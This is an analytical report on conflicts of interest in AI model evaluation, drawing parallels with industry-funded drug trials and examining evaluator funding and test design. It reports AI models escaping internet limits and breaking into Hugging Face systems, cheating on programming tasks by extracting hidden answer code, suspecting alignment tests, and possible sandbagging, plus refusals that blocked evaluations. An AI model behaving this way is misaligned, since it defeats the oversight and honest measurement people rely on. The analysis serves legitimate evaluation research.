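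These comparisons are about how well drugs work. The evidence is less clear for harms, which are the closer parallel to AI testing. Papers on the Danish trials gave incomplete data on a median of 65% of harm outcomes, compared with 50% of outcomes on how well the treatment worked. Significant differences in harm were more likely than others to be fully reported. This doesn't necessarily mean that companies are open about side effects, because Chan and colleagues did not record which treatment the differences favoured, and a significant difference can mean that the new drug had fewer side effects.

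Harms can also disappear from the results when staff classify them. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes antidepressant trials in which staff recorded suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts as "emotional lability", treatment failure or dropping out. A reader who searched the results for suicide attempts would not have found them.

### Contracts between sponsors and researchers

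Companies usually rely on academic doctors to recruit and treat trial patients. Their agreement can cover who owns the data and who may publish. *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, the Danish version of a 2006 paper by Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, examined the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials from 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 restricted the researchers in other ways. None of the published reports mentioned these terms. The team found similar restrictions in 44 protocols from 2004.

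A larger study found much the same in other countries. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 protocols of trials with industry involvement, approved by ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned an agreement on publication, 393 (86%) gave the company the right to block a paper or at least to review it. The wording was often too ambiguous to tell a veto from a right to comment, so this figure is not a count of vetoes.

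Most of the resulting papers didn't tell readers about the terms. Kasenda and colleagues compared the protocol with the paper for 268 trials, and 197 of the papers didn't mention the agreement. In 25 papers, a statement suggested that the authors had been free to publish as they liked, but the protocols for 18 of those trials restricted them.

More recent contracts look similar. Paludan-Müller and colleagues used freedom of information requests to get documents on 42 trials that Danish committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. The sponsor could delay publication in 21 of the trials. In 13, the researchers had to comply with the sponsor's comments on their drafts. Restrictions applied to 29 of the 32 trials that were entirely company-sponsored, but to only one of the ten with partial industry support. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents,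 so they could not publish detailed examples.

Some contracts also let the sponsor influence a trial while it is running. In 23 of the 42 trials the company could stop early for any reason, and in eight it could look at the data as they came in. A company with both rights could stop when its drug happened to be ahead. Paludan-Müller and colleagues cite a 2010 review which found that trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work exaggerated its effect by 29%, compared with trials of the same treatment that ran to the end. This was true even of trials that had set their stopping rules in advance. Drotrecogin alfa, for example, won approval based on a trial that stopped early. A later trial found no significant benefit, and Eli Lilly withdrew the drug from the US market in 2011.

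These studies count the powers that companies hold, not how often they use them. A company may want to review a draft to correct errors or protect a patent application. Kasenda and colleagues also found that 60% of company-sponsored trials ended in a full journal article, the same share as for trials that academic researchers sponsored with some industry support. This is some evidence that companies don't routinely block publication, but it doesn't rule out changes to what the papers said. A researcher who knows that the sponsor will read the draft might also soften it without being asked.

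### What an outsider would need to see

A published paper alone would rarely reveal any of these mechanisms. Most of the studies above were possible only because an ethics committee or regulator had kept documents from before the results were known.

| Mechanism | Stage | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Poor dose for the rival drug | Protocol | Planned and actual doses, and the range that independent guidelines recommend |
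| Favourable choice of patients | Protocol | Entry criteria and patients' earlier treatments |
| Short follow-up or a loose margin for equivalence | Protocol | The planned length and margin, with reasons and a date |
| Surrogate or composite endpoint | Protocol | Evidence that the surrogate predicts patients' health, or results for each part of the composite |
| Stopping at a favourable moment | During the trial | Stopping rules, and a record of who saw the data and when |
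| Switched primary endpoint | Analysis | The original protocol and every dated amendment |
| Missing or reclassified outcomes | Analysis and writing | A full list of planned outcomes, all the results, and the original descriptions of side effects |
| Missing trials | Publication | A list of all trials, made before anyone knew the results |
| Failed trial presented as a success | Publication | The planned analysis and its result |
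| Sponsor's control over the paper | Contract | The contract, the drafts and the sponsor's comments |

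## How are outside evaluators of AI models paid, and is refusing payment better?

Some outside evaluators charge developers for testing their models. METR, the best-known evaluator that refuses developers' money, relies mainly on donations, though it accepts free access to their models. It still needs developers' permission to test unreleased models, and its donors may have interests of their own.

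Nobody has measured whether paid evaluators report milder findings about AI models than unpaid ones, though the drug-trial studies give some reason to expect it. The case for or against payment therefore depends mostly on how the current arrangements work.

### Anthropic's deal with Accenture

Accenture was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, on 18 September 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic says the work includes red teaming, tests of safeguards and alignment assessments, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

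Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. This money could pay for staff, training or computers rather than being a fee, and the total doesn't show how much of Anthropic's share will go to Accenture. An expected investment is also a weaker commitment than a contract to spend the money.

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic is paying for the work itself, and that it said when announcing the deal that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet. This is a reasonable defence of paying an evaluator, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic picked one that does so much other business with it. In its announcement, Anthropic cited Accenture's understanding of how companies use AI. Accenture presumably gained much of that understanding by helping companies adopt AI, including Anthropic's,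 so the same business that qualifies it for the job also creates the conflict.

Much of that business dates from a December 2025 deal, which included a programme to train about 30,000 Accenture employees. TechInformed describes a joint product, centred on Claude Code, to help companies' technology chiefs expand AI-powered software development. Accenture and Anthropic are also developing products for banks, healthcare and government, where security and governance requirements had slowed AI adoption. A reassuring evaluation of Anthropic's models could help Accenture sell to those customers.

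Accenture has conflicting interests when it evaluates Anthropic's models. Eight days before the Anthropic deal, it announced a similar one with OpenAI to give ChatGPT to tens of thousands of its staff. If a bad report drove clients away from Anthropic's models, Accenture could offer them OpenAI's instead. In May 2026, Anthropic and three financial firms also launched a company, backed by about $1.5 billion, that puts Anthropic's engineers and models to work inside mid-sized businesses. Fortune (2026) described it as a direct competitor to the world's largest consulting firms, of which Accenture is one. Accenture is therefore Anthropic's customer and sales partner, but also its competitor. These interests may partly cancel out, but a reader of an Accenture evaluation couldn't tell whether they had.

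The open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared on the day of the Accenture announcement. It came from AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, and was signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories welcomed embedded evaluation and did not object to developers paying for it. But they said developers should not own or govern their evaluators, and evaluators should not take payment that depends on their findings. They also said evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer and should be confident of keeping their funding after an unflattering report.

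The signatories didn't define "significant", but Accenture's business with Anthropic seems to qualify on any ordinary reading. A five-year plan gives Accenture some protection from losing its funding over an unflattering report, but only if the contract prevents Anthropic from cutting the money early.

Some of the signatories work for organisations that could compete with Accenture for these jobs, including Transluce, SecureBio and METR. A ban on evaluators doing other significant business with the developers they test could exclude many large consultancies, which would help those organisations. The signatories signed as individuals, and their interest doesn't make the ban a bad rule. Enron's auditor had the kind of other business with its client that the ban would prohibit.

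### How developers choose their evaluators

When Anthropic announced METR's embedded work on 15 October 2026, it also named SecureBio, which tests what models know about virology, as an evaluator. Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. Anthropic's rule against financial dependence is looser than the open letter's in one respect. Accenture could satisfy Anthropic's rule and still fail the letter's, because a global consultancy can do a lot of business with Anthropic without depending on it.

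OpenAI made similar plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside evaluators to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the evaluators for a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

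OpenAI chose what each evaluator would examine, though it left some of them room to set their own priorities. METR, for instance, can decide what to look for in the records of OpenAI's largest training run of one type. The evaluators' relationships with OpenAI also differ, and each involves more than a fee.

Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. In the pilot it will help monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs, mainly for the company's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A possible sale gives an evaluator's owners a large secondary interest, because an unfavorable report could end the talks. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that its owners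 put other things ahead of a sale. The conflict would also do less harm here than in a public verdict on safety, since OpenAI's researchers want to know what is wrong with their model and can check much of the work themselves.

Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI before. In a new pilot, a team of six will spend four months inside the company, looking for signs that its models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint research, including tests of training that OpenAI designed to stop its models from scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals of their own. One of the pilot's questions is whether OpenAI's training rewards models for undermining their controls. Apollo's earlier work probably makes it better at answering this, but may also make it slower to see faults in methods it has already studied alongside the people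 who built them. Refusing a fee would not change how long or how closely the two have worked together.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project in which Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and manipulation. Short projects limit how close an evaluator gets to its client, but the question of renewal also comes up sooner.

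A developer can shape the overall verdict by choosing its evaluators, even if it pays none of them and all of them are honest. When the evidence about a model is unclear, six of ten competent evaluators might call its risk low and four might call it high. A developer that picked three of the ten at random would get three "low" verdicts one time in six (6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 = 1/6). A developer that knew how each evaluator tended to judge such evidence could get three every time.

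Nothing public shows that Anthropic or OpenAI has chosen evaluators in this way. Mowshowitz criticises the terms of OpenAI's pilot but thinks all four evaluators were good choices. Anthropic gave METR deeper access after METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The open letter's signatories want developers to embed several organisations with differing views. That would help if the views really differ, which is hard to guarantee while the developer chooses the organisations.

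### Who accepts what

OpenAI says it offers every outside evaluator compensation, in money or free use of its models, because the field needs to be well funded and sustainable.

According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally charges its clients fair market value and considers this the right arrangement until the field develops better ones. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome of its work, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It probably accepts fees but not grants because a fee buys a defined piece of work, whereas a grant is closer to a gift and could grow without anyone asking what it was for. However, a market price is hard to establish when there are so few sellers, so an outsider would struggle to tell a fair fee from a generous one.

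Apollo also takes people off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation being tested. This rule covers a researcher who owns shares in OpenAI, but it can't address Apollo's own interest in being hired again, because Apollo can't recuse itself from its own evaluations.

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. According to its website, its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals, pooled charitable funds and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

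METR has tightened its rule on gifts from developers' staff. It used to allow donations from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Now it can't accept any donation that an employee of a leading AI company makes or directs. Employees often own shares in their company, so under the old rule nearly half of METR's funding could have come from people with a financial stake in the models it tested. The new rule prevents this for current employees, but the version on METR's website doesn't mention investors or former employees.

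METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of developers' models (tokens are the units of text by which developers charge). This is compensation by OpenAI's definition. METR uses the tokens for its other research and engineering as well as for testing the developer's model, so they cover costs it would otherwise have to meet from donations. Tokens used only for testing that model would matter little, since any evaluator has to run a model to test it.

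| Evaluator | Who pays for its evaluations | Other ties to developers | What it could lose if a developer dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Joint products, large-scale use of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | Testing income, access and perhaps joint sales |
| Apollo Research | Usually the client, at a market rate | Joint research with OpenAI | Fees, access and research partners |
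| METR | Mostly donors | Free use of models | Access and free tokens |

### The argument for charging

The best reason for evaluators to accept payment is that a lack of money can bias results in the developer's favour, even when the evaluator has no wish to please anyone. Testing well is expensive. METR competes with AI companies for staff and has said that its fundraising limits how many people it can hire. An evaluator with too few people will run fewer tests and put less effort into elicitation, and both can make a dangerous model look safe.

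Someone has to pay for the testing, and developers have the money and profit from the models. They can also start paying at once, without waiting for a new law or fund. Few people would expect accountants or building inspectors to rely on donations. Apollo Research argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries.

Payment may also make the relationship more professional. A developer that buys a defined piece of work has promised something in return, while one that lets in a volunteer may feel free to cut the work short. This part of the argument is weaker, because an unpaid agreement can include firm promises too. METR's agreement with Anthropic, for example, gave it the right to tell readers about redactions when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration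 at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The argument also requires that the fee not influence the findings. Ruling out payment that depends on the result doesn't remove the worry about repeat business. Having more clients would reduce that worry, because an evaluator would lose a fifth of its income if one of five equal clients left, and half if one of two left. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, though, so an evaluator that specialises in them can't spread its income very widely. Arthur Andersen also complicates the comparison with established industries, since it was a well-paid professional firm when it audited Enron.

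### The argument for refusing

An evaluator that refuses payment from a developer has no fee to lose if its findings are unfavorable. The rest of the case for refusing payment depends on whether fees influence findings, whether enough money is available elsewhere, and how much else the developer controls.

The evidence that fees matter comes from medicine. But in the psychiatric drug trials that Oostrom compared, much of the funding effect seems to come from companies leaving weak trials unpublished, not from researchers softening their work to please sponsors. Refusing a fee would do little to prevent this if the developer still controlled publication. The medical evidence is therefore a stronger reason to be suspicious of sponsors' control in general than to think that refusing fees would fix the problem.

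METR has raised a lot of money without charging developers, but it's unclear whether ten evaluators could do the same. Donors can also change their minds, and a new evaluator without METR's reputation might need developers' money to operate at all.

A developer can have considerable control over an evaluation it doesn't pay for. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, using ten business days of model access that Anthropic gave it. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Charging for the work would have given Anthropic one more means of influence, but METR would have needed the same access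 and information.

METR depends less on free tokens than on access, at least for models that are already on sale. If a developer stopped providing free tokens, METR could ask its donors to pay for the same usage. Donors couldn't buy access to an unreleased model, because it isn't on public sale.

### Do donors have conflicts of interest too?

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that evaluators who don't take developers' money are still not very independent. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. Much of the charitable money comes from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good and counts AI risk among its priorities. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI and at a charity that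 funds AI safety before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum.

Bak-Coleman uses a test from METR's own conflict of interest policy. METR's staff are supposed to write down the details of any potential conflict and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published them. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that charities funded by the same investors supported the groups that check them. He thinks most people would find it hard to trust those groups, whatever the individuals' intentions.

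This is a fair point about public trust, but METR's test is about staff who work on a particular assessment, and Bak-Coleman extends it to the donors behind a whole field. A donor's shares in Anthropic would influence a report on Anthropic only if the evaluator thought the donor might punish it for an unfavorable report. That is plausible when one donor supplies most of the evaluator's budget, but much less so when there are dozens of donors. Bak-Coleman describes the connections but doesn't try to show that they have changed any findings.

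Donors could also push evaluators in the opposite direction. Donors who give because they fear an AI catastrophe may be more impressed by alarming results than by reassuring ones, and an evaluator that keeps finding little danger might struggle to raise funds. This pressure would tend to offset a developer's influence on the same evaluation, but it would still be a bias, and readers can't know how large either bias is.

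### Figures that evaluators don't publish

OpenAI and Apollo Research have published their policies on payment, but no public source appears to give the fee for a particular evaluation, the share of an evaluator's income that comes from each developer, or the value of METR's free tokens. OpenAI's standard terms make its agreements with evaluators confidential, so the evaluators may not be allowed to reveal their fees.

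The fee alone would not be enough for readers to judge an evaluator's independence. Suppose a developer pays $2 million for a test to a laboratory with a total income of $5 million, and the same fee to a consultancy with an income of $50 billion. The fee is 40% of the laboratory's income and 0.004% of the consultancy's, so the consultancy looks far more independent. Now suppose the consultancy also earns $100 million a year from products that use the developer's models. That is 50 times the fee, and although it is only 0.2% of the consultancy's income, the managers who run that line of business might care about it a great deal. Readers would need to know about all the money that passes between the two companies, and whether the people doing the tests report to the people selling the products.

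Some evaluators also have products. Transluce offers Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave, and Apollo Research promotes one called Watcher. If a developer became a major customer for either tool, its purchases would be "other significant commercial business" of the kind the open letter warns against, even though neither organisation resembles a consultancy.

Even fully disclosing the payments would not show whether they had affected the findings. Testing that would require paid and unpaid evaluators to examine the same model for the same thing. OpenAI's pilot comes close, because it includes both Apollo Research, which normally charges, and METR, which doesn't. But OpenAI has given them different questions, so if one writes a less critical report, it may just have found less to worry about.

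## Can a developer tilt an AI evaluation through its design?

A developer can make a dangerous model look safe without changing any results by agreeing to a test that is too small or too weak to find the danger. In evaluations published in 2025 and 2026, outside testers had little time and only partial access, and experiments show that a small computing budget can greatly lower a model's score. Nobody has shown that a developer imposed such limits to get a milder report.

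### The incentive to find nothing

Running a trial carelessly tends to hide a drug's benefit, so drug companies have a commercial reason to run trials carefully. This may help explain why company-funded trials do well on the standard checks.

A developer that commissions a test for dangerous abilities usually benefits from a low score. If the evaluator finds that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer may have to delay the release or add expensive safeguards. If the evaluator finds nothing, the developer can release the model and cite the test, so it can benefit from a weak test simply by not fixing it.

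This also makes measuring many outcomes a disadvantage for the developer, because each extra danger test is another chance of bad news rather than of a lucky success.

The incentive changes when a high score helps to sell the model. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests, calling the model "the best model we've ever tested". For a test like that, a developer wants strong elicitation and a generous budget. For some abilities, a developer has reasons to want both high and low scores. Skill at programming attracts customers, but it also brings a model closer to automating AI research, which developers treat as a danger. The incentive to find nothing is probably strongest for abilities with no market, such as help with weapons.

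Developers can also advertise safety scores. On the same page, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in one test, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% when it ran without production safeguards. Readers would need to know whether Astra also ran without those safeguards and how many cases were tested, because 0% of a few cases is weaker evidence than 0% of many.

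### How many attempts it takes to find a rare failure

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. Each attempt has a 0.999 chance of going well, so the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* attempts is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each attempt, a test of 300 attempts has about a 26% chance of finding at least one failure, and a test of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. A developer that cut the test from 3,000 attempts to 300 would therefore raise its chance of a clean report from about 5% to 74%, and every number in the report would still be correct.

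A report of no failures puts an upper limit on how often the model fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, the highest failure rate that fits the result at 95% confidence. No failures in 300 attempts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, and no failures in 3,000 with a rate of up to 0.1%. If OpenAI's 0% came from 30 cases, the true rate could be as high as 10%.

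The sponsor of a non-inferiority trial also benefits from finding no difference. But a trial that is too small can't rule out a difference larger than the margin set in its protocol. A developer could likewise commit to a maximum failure rate and pay for enough attempts to rule out anything higher.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the attempts are independent and representative. Suppose the 300 attempts are 30 prompts run ten times each. If the model nearly always responds to a prompt in the same way, the evaluator has learned about only 30 situations, and the upper limit is about 10%, not 1%. The attempts also have to resemble what the model will face after release. Attackers look for prompts that work, so a clean result on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of how the model will respond to attacks. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and running more attempts of the same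 kind won't fix that.

Some real failures are much rarer than one in 1,000. Anthropic found certain unwanted actions by Claude Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. At a rate of one in 10,000, an outside tester would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. A service that gives a million responses a day would produce about 100 such failures daily, so the developer's own monitoring can find failures that a short outside test would almost certainly miss.

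### Seven choices and their counterparts in trials

A developer can influence an evaluation through at least seven choices. In the table, "practice" means that published sources show evaluations working this way, for whatever reason. "Opportunity" means that developers can influence the choice and that experiments show it can change a result. In every row, the idea that commercial interest sways the choice is inferred by analogy with drug trials.

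| Design choice | Nearest counterpart in a trial | Evidence from AI | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks in scope | The outcomes that the trial measures | Outside tests cover a few kinds of risk | Practice |
| Model version | The product that patients take | An evaluator tested an earlier version than the one released | Practice |
| Safeguards on or off | A second drug that suppresses side effects | Safeguards kept testers from measuring a model's abilities | Practice |
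| Elicitation effort | The dose | Better tools raise scores | Opportunity |
| Time and budget | The length of the trial | Some evaluators had under a week; larger computing budgets raise scores | Practice for time, opportunity for budget |
| Information about training | Earlier findings that the company gives the trial's doctors | Evaluators lacked information they needed | Practice |
| Threshold for concern | The primary endpoint and margin | Developers set thresholds and judge close cases themselves | Practice |

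### Risks in scope

Evaluations in which developers share non-public information mostly cover biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and deception by the model. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a developer's safety culture. Individual evaluations are narrower still. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it did not assess the model's alignment or its potential for misuse. This may simply reflect what METR specialises in, but a reader who learns that METR tested a model could easily assume it checked more.

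Most outside tests have also left out the systems in which developers use their own models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI's containment had not yet had meaningful independent scrutiny. We can't know whether outsiders would have found the weakness, but there is some evidence that they can find weaknesses of this kind. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

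The developer may supply the test requests. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, it used malicious requests that OpenAI provided, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Supplying the requests gives a developer some control over what counts as an attack. In this case, AISI still found a single method that bypassed the safeguards across the supplied requests.

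### Model version and safeguards

METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released, and got access only a week before the release. OpenAI gave METR better access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, providing both the final version and a "railfree" one (METR, 2026).

Evaluators can't always have both plenty of time and the final model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may change a good deal in the last 20 business days before release, so an evaluator who starts early may test something quite different from the product. Repeating the most important tests on the final version would help. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers switch to a weaker or compressed model without telling anyone when their systems are overloaded, so evaluators may also not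 know which version they are using.

Evaluators can test a model with its safeguards on to learn how well they work, or with them off to learn what the model could do if someone defeated them. A model that refuses every question about dangerous viruses would score zero on a virology test, just like a model that knows no virology. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) recommends testing models without anything suppressing their abilities when the aim is to estimate an upper limit on risk. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, argues that European regulators should be able to test both versions. Some developers have published only the results with safeguards on, according to Charnock and colleagues.

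Safeguards can also spoil a test by accident. Several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the model refused some of their prompts and that Anthropic's system sent others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had little to gain, since the refusals and rerouting would tend to lower the scores that help sell the model.

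### Elicitation, time and budget

The best experimental evidence concerns computing budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, under different token limits. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the leading models' time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14.

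A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who set a lower limit would have reported that every model failed.

The number of tokens a model may use in a test could decide whether it counts as dangerous. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing firm Irregular, includes the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A developer with a danger threshold of 20% would find the model below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

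A larger token budget need not be expensive. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. Costs climb on hard tasks, where each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. There is also no obvious budget at which to stop, because performance in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* kept rising with the budget without levelling off. An evaluator in that position can report only a lower limit on what the model can do.

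Computing budgets matter less in some fields. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Tests of written advice about biology may therefore be less sensitive to budget than cyber tests, though poor prompting can still distort their results.

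The tools given to an agent can also affect its score. In OpenAI's own cyber tests, GPT-5.5 did better with software that condensed the record of its earlier work during long tasks. OpenAI calls it "a measurement failure" when a test avoidably fails to bring out a model's full abilities. It advises evaluators on how to get the most out of its models, and asks those testing capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its programming agent. A developer that wanted only reassuring results would not do this, because it makes dangerous abilities easier to find. But OpenAI also sells Codex, so high scores with it help the company's business. Evaluators who rely on OpenAI's advice also may not look for methods that the company hasn't thought of.

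Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, while METR had four weeks with GPT-5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, and often find only obvious problems. This is plausible, but they don't measure how much more evaluators find with extra time, so the evidence on time is weaker than the evidence on computing budgets.

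Evaluators who work inside the developer still face these limits. After the Hugging Face incident, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to analyse that they delegated much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable, according to a paper on embedded assessments by Charnock, Williams and colleagues.

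### Information about the model

When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it said it had "limited access to information about the model" that it needed to interpret the results. It also warned that its test was "not robust to sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance (both quoted in Uuk). A model that scores poorly on a test for dangerous abilities may therefore still have them.

Reading a model's reasoning can help evaluators tell whether it behaved well only because it suspected a test. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a test in which high scores might lead its developer to remove the ability or block the model's release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% in the comparison samples. Apollo would have missed this without access to the reasoning. OpenAI, which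 describes the result, accepts that the model's apparent suspicion is a reason for caution.

Evaluators also need to know what the developer trained the model on, because a model could pass a test for deception if it had seen the questions before. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers rarely, if ever, show evaluators the training data, and often won't promise to keep evaluators' questions out of future training. Apollo worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception could have come from memorised tests or awareness of the evaluation rather than good behaviour.

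Some developers have since agreed to give evaluators much deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, along with the models' unedited reasoning.

### The threshold for concern

Developers set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities and decide whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could help with existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons but had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A conflict of interest can most easily affect a close call, and Anthropic made this one even though it would bear the cost of stricter precautions.

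Tests may also stop giving clear results as models improve. A forum critique, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, objects that Anthropic's judgement about how far Claude Opus 4.6 could work on its own rested mainly on a survey of 16 people inside the company. In one test, the model had sped up a program 427-fold, far above the 100-fold threshold. Expert judgement may be the best evidence left once a test is too easy, but employees have a stake in the conclusion.

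How evaluators score a test can matter as much as where the threshold lies. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's programming tasks, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the length of task that the model completes half the time under three scoring rules:

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
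| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

If a developer's threshold were 50 hours, the choice of scoring rule alone would determine whether the model crossed it. METR published all three estimates and considered none of them robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far beyond its rivals. METR's usual rule gave the lowest estimate, but an evaluator who chose that rule after seeing the results and published only that estimate would be doing something close to switching the endpoint of a clinical trial.

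Tests for dangerous capabilities also use surrogate endpoints, because it would be unethical to test whether a model helps someone carry out a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) advises reviewers to ask whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. A developer could raise this doubt only after a bad result. This inference comes from how trial sponsors handle endpoints, and the practice has not been documented in AI.

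### Security, release dates and immature methods

Developers have good reasons for some limits on evaluators' access. Detailed outputs can let an outsider work out a model's size and structure, and an evaluator who works for several developers could carry knowledge from one to another. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, identify seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model and stolen login details. Google supported their work, but the risks are real. They also found no widely accepted account of which tests need which kind of access, so a cautious developer has little guidance.

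Security is a good reason to keep a model's parameters on the developer's own machines, but a poor reason to limit outside testers to a week with an interface much like the one customers will soon use. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of the risks with measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms.

Release deadlines explain short tests better than a desire for weak tests does, because longer access takes up employees' time and may delay the launch. But wanting to launch on time is itself a commercial interest, so the conflict of interest remains even if the developer doesn't intend to weaken the test.

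Much of the weakness in AI evaluations has nothing to do with developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes little agreement on how to run outside assessments or what they should cover. Google DeepMind's researchers consider it an open question how much elicitation is appropriate. AISI, a public body, used a limit of 2.5 million tokens in its published estimates and acknowledged that this understated what models could do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that academic researchers may also get less out of models than the models are capable of, for example by writing poor prompts. A low token budget or a weak set-up is therefore not evidence of a developer's influence.

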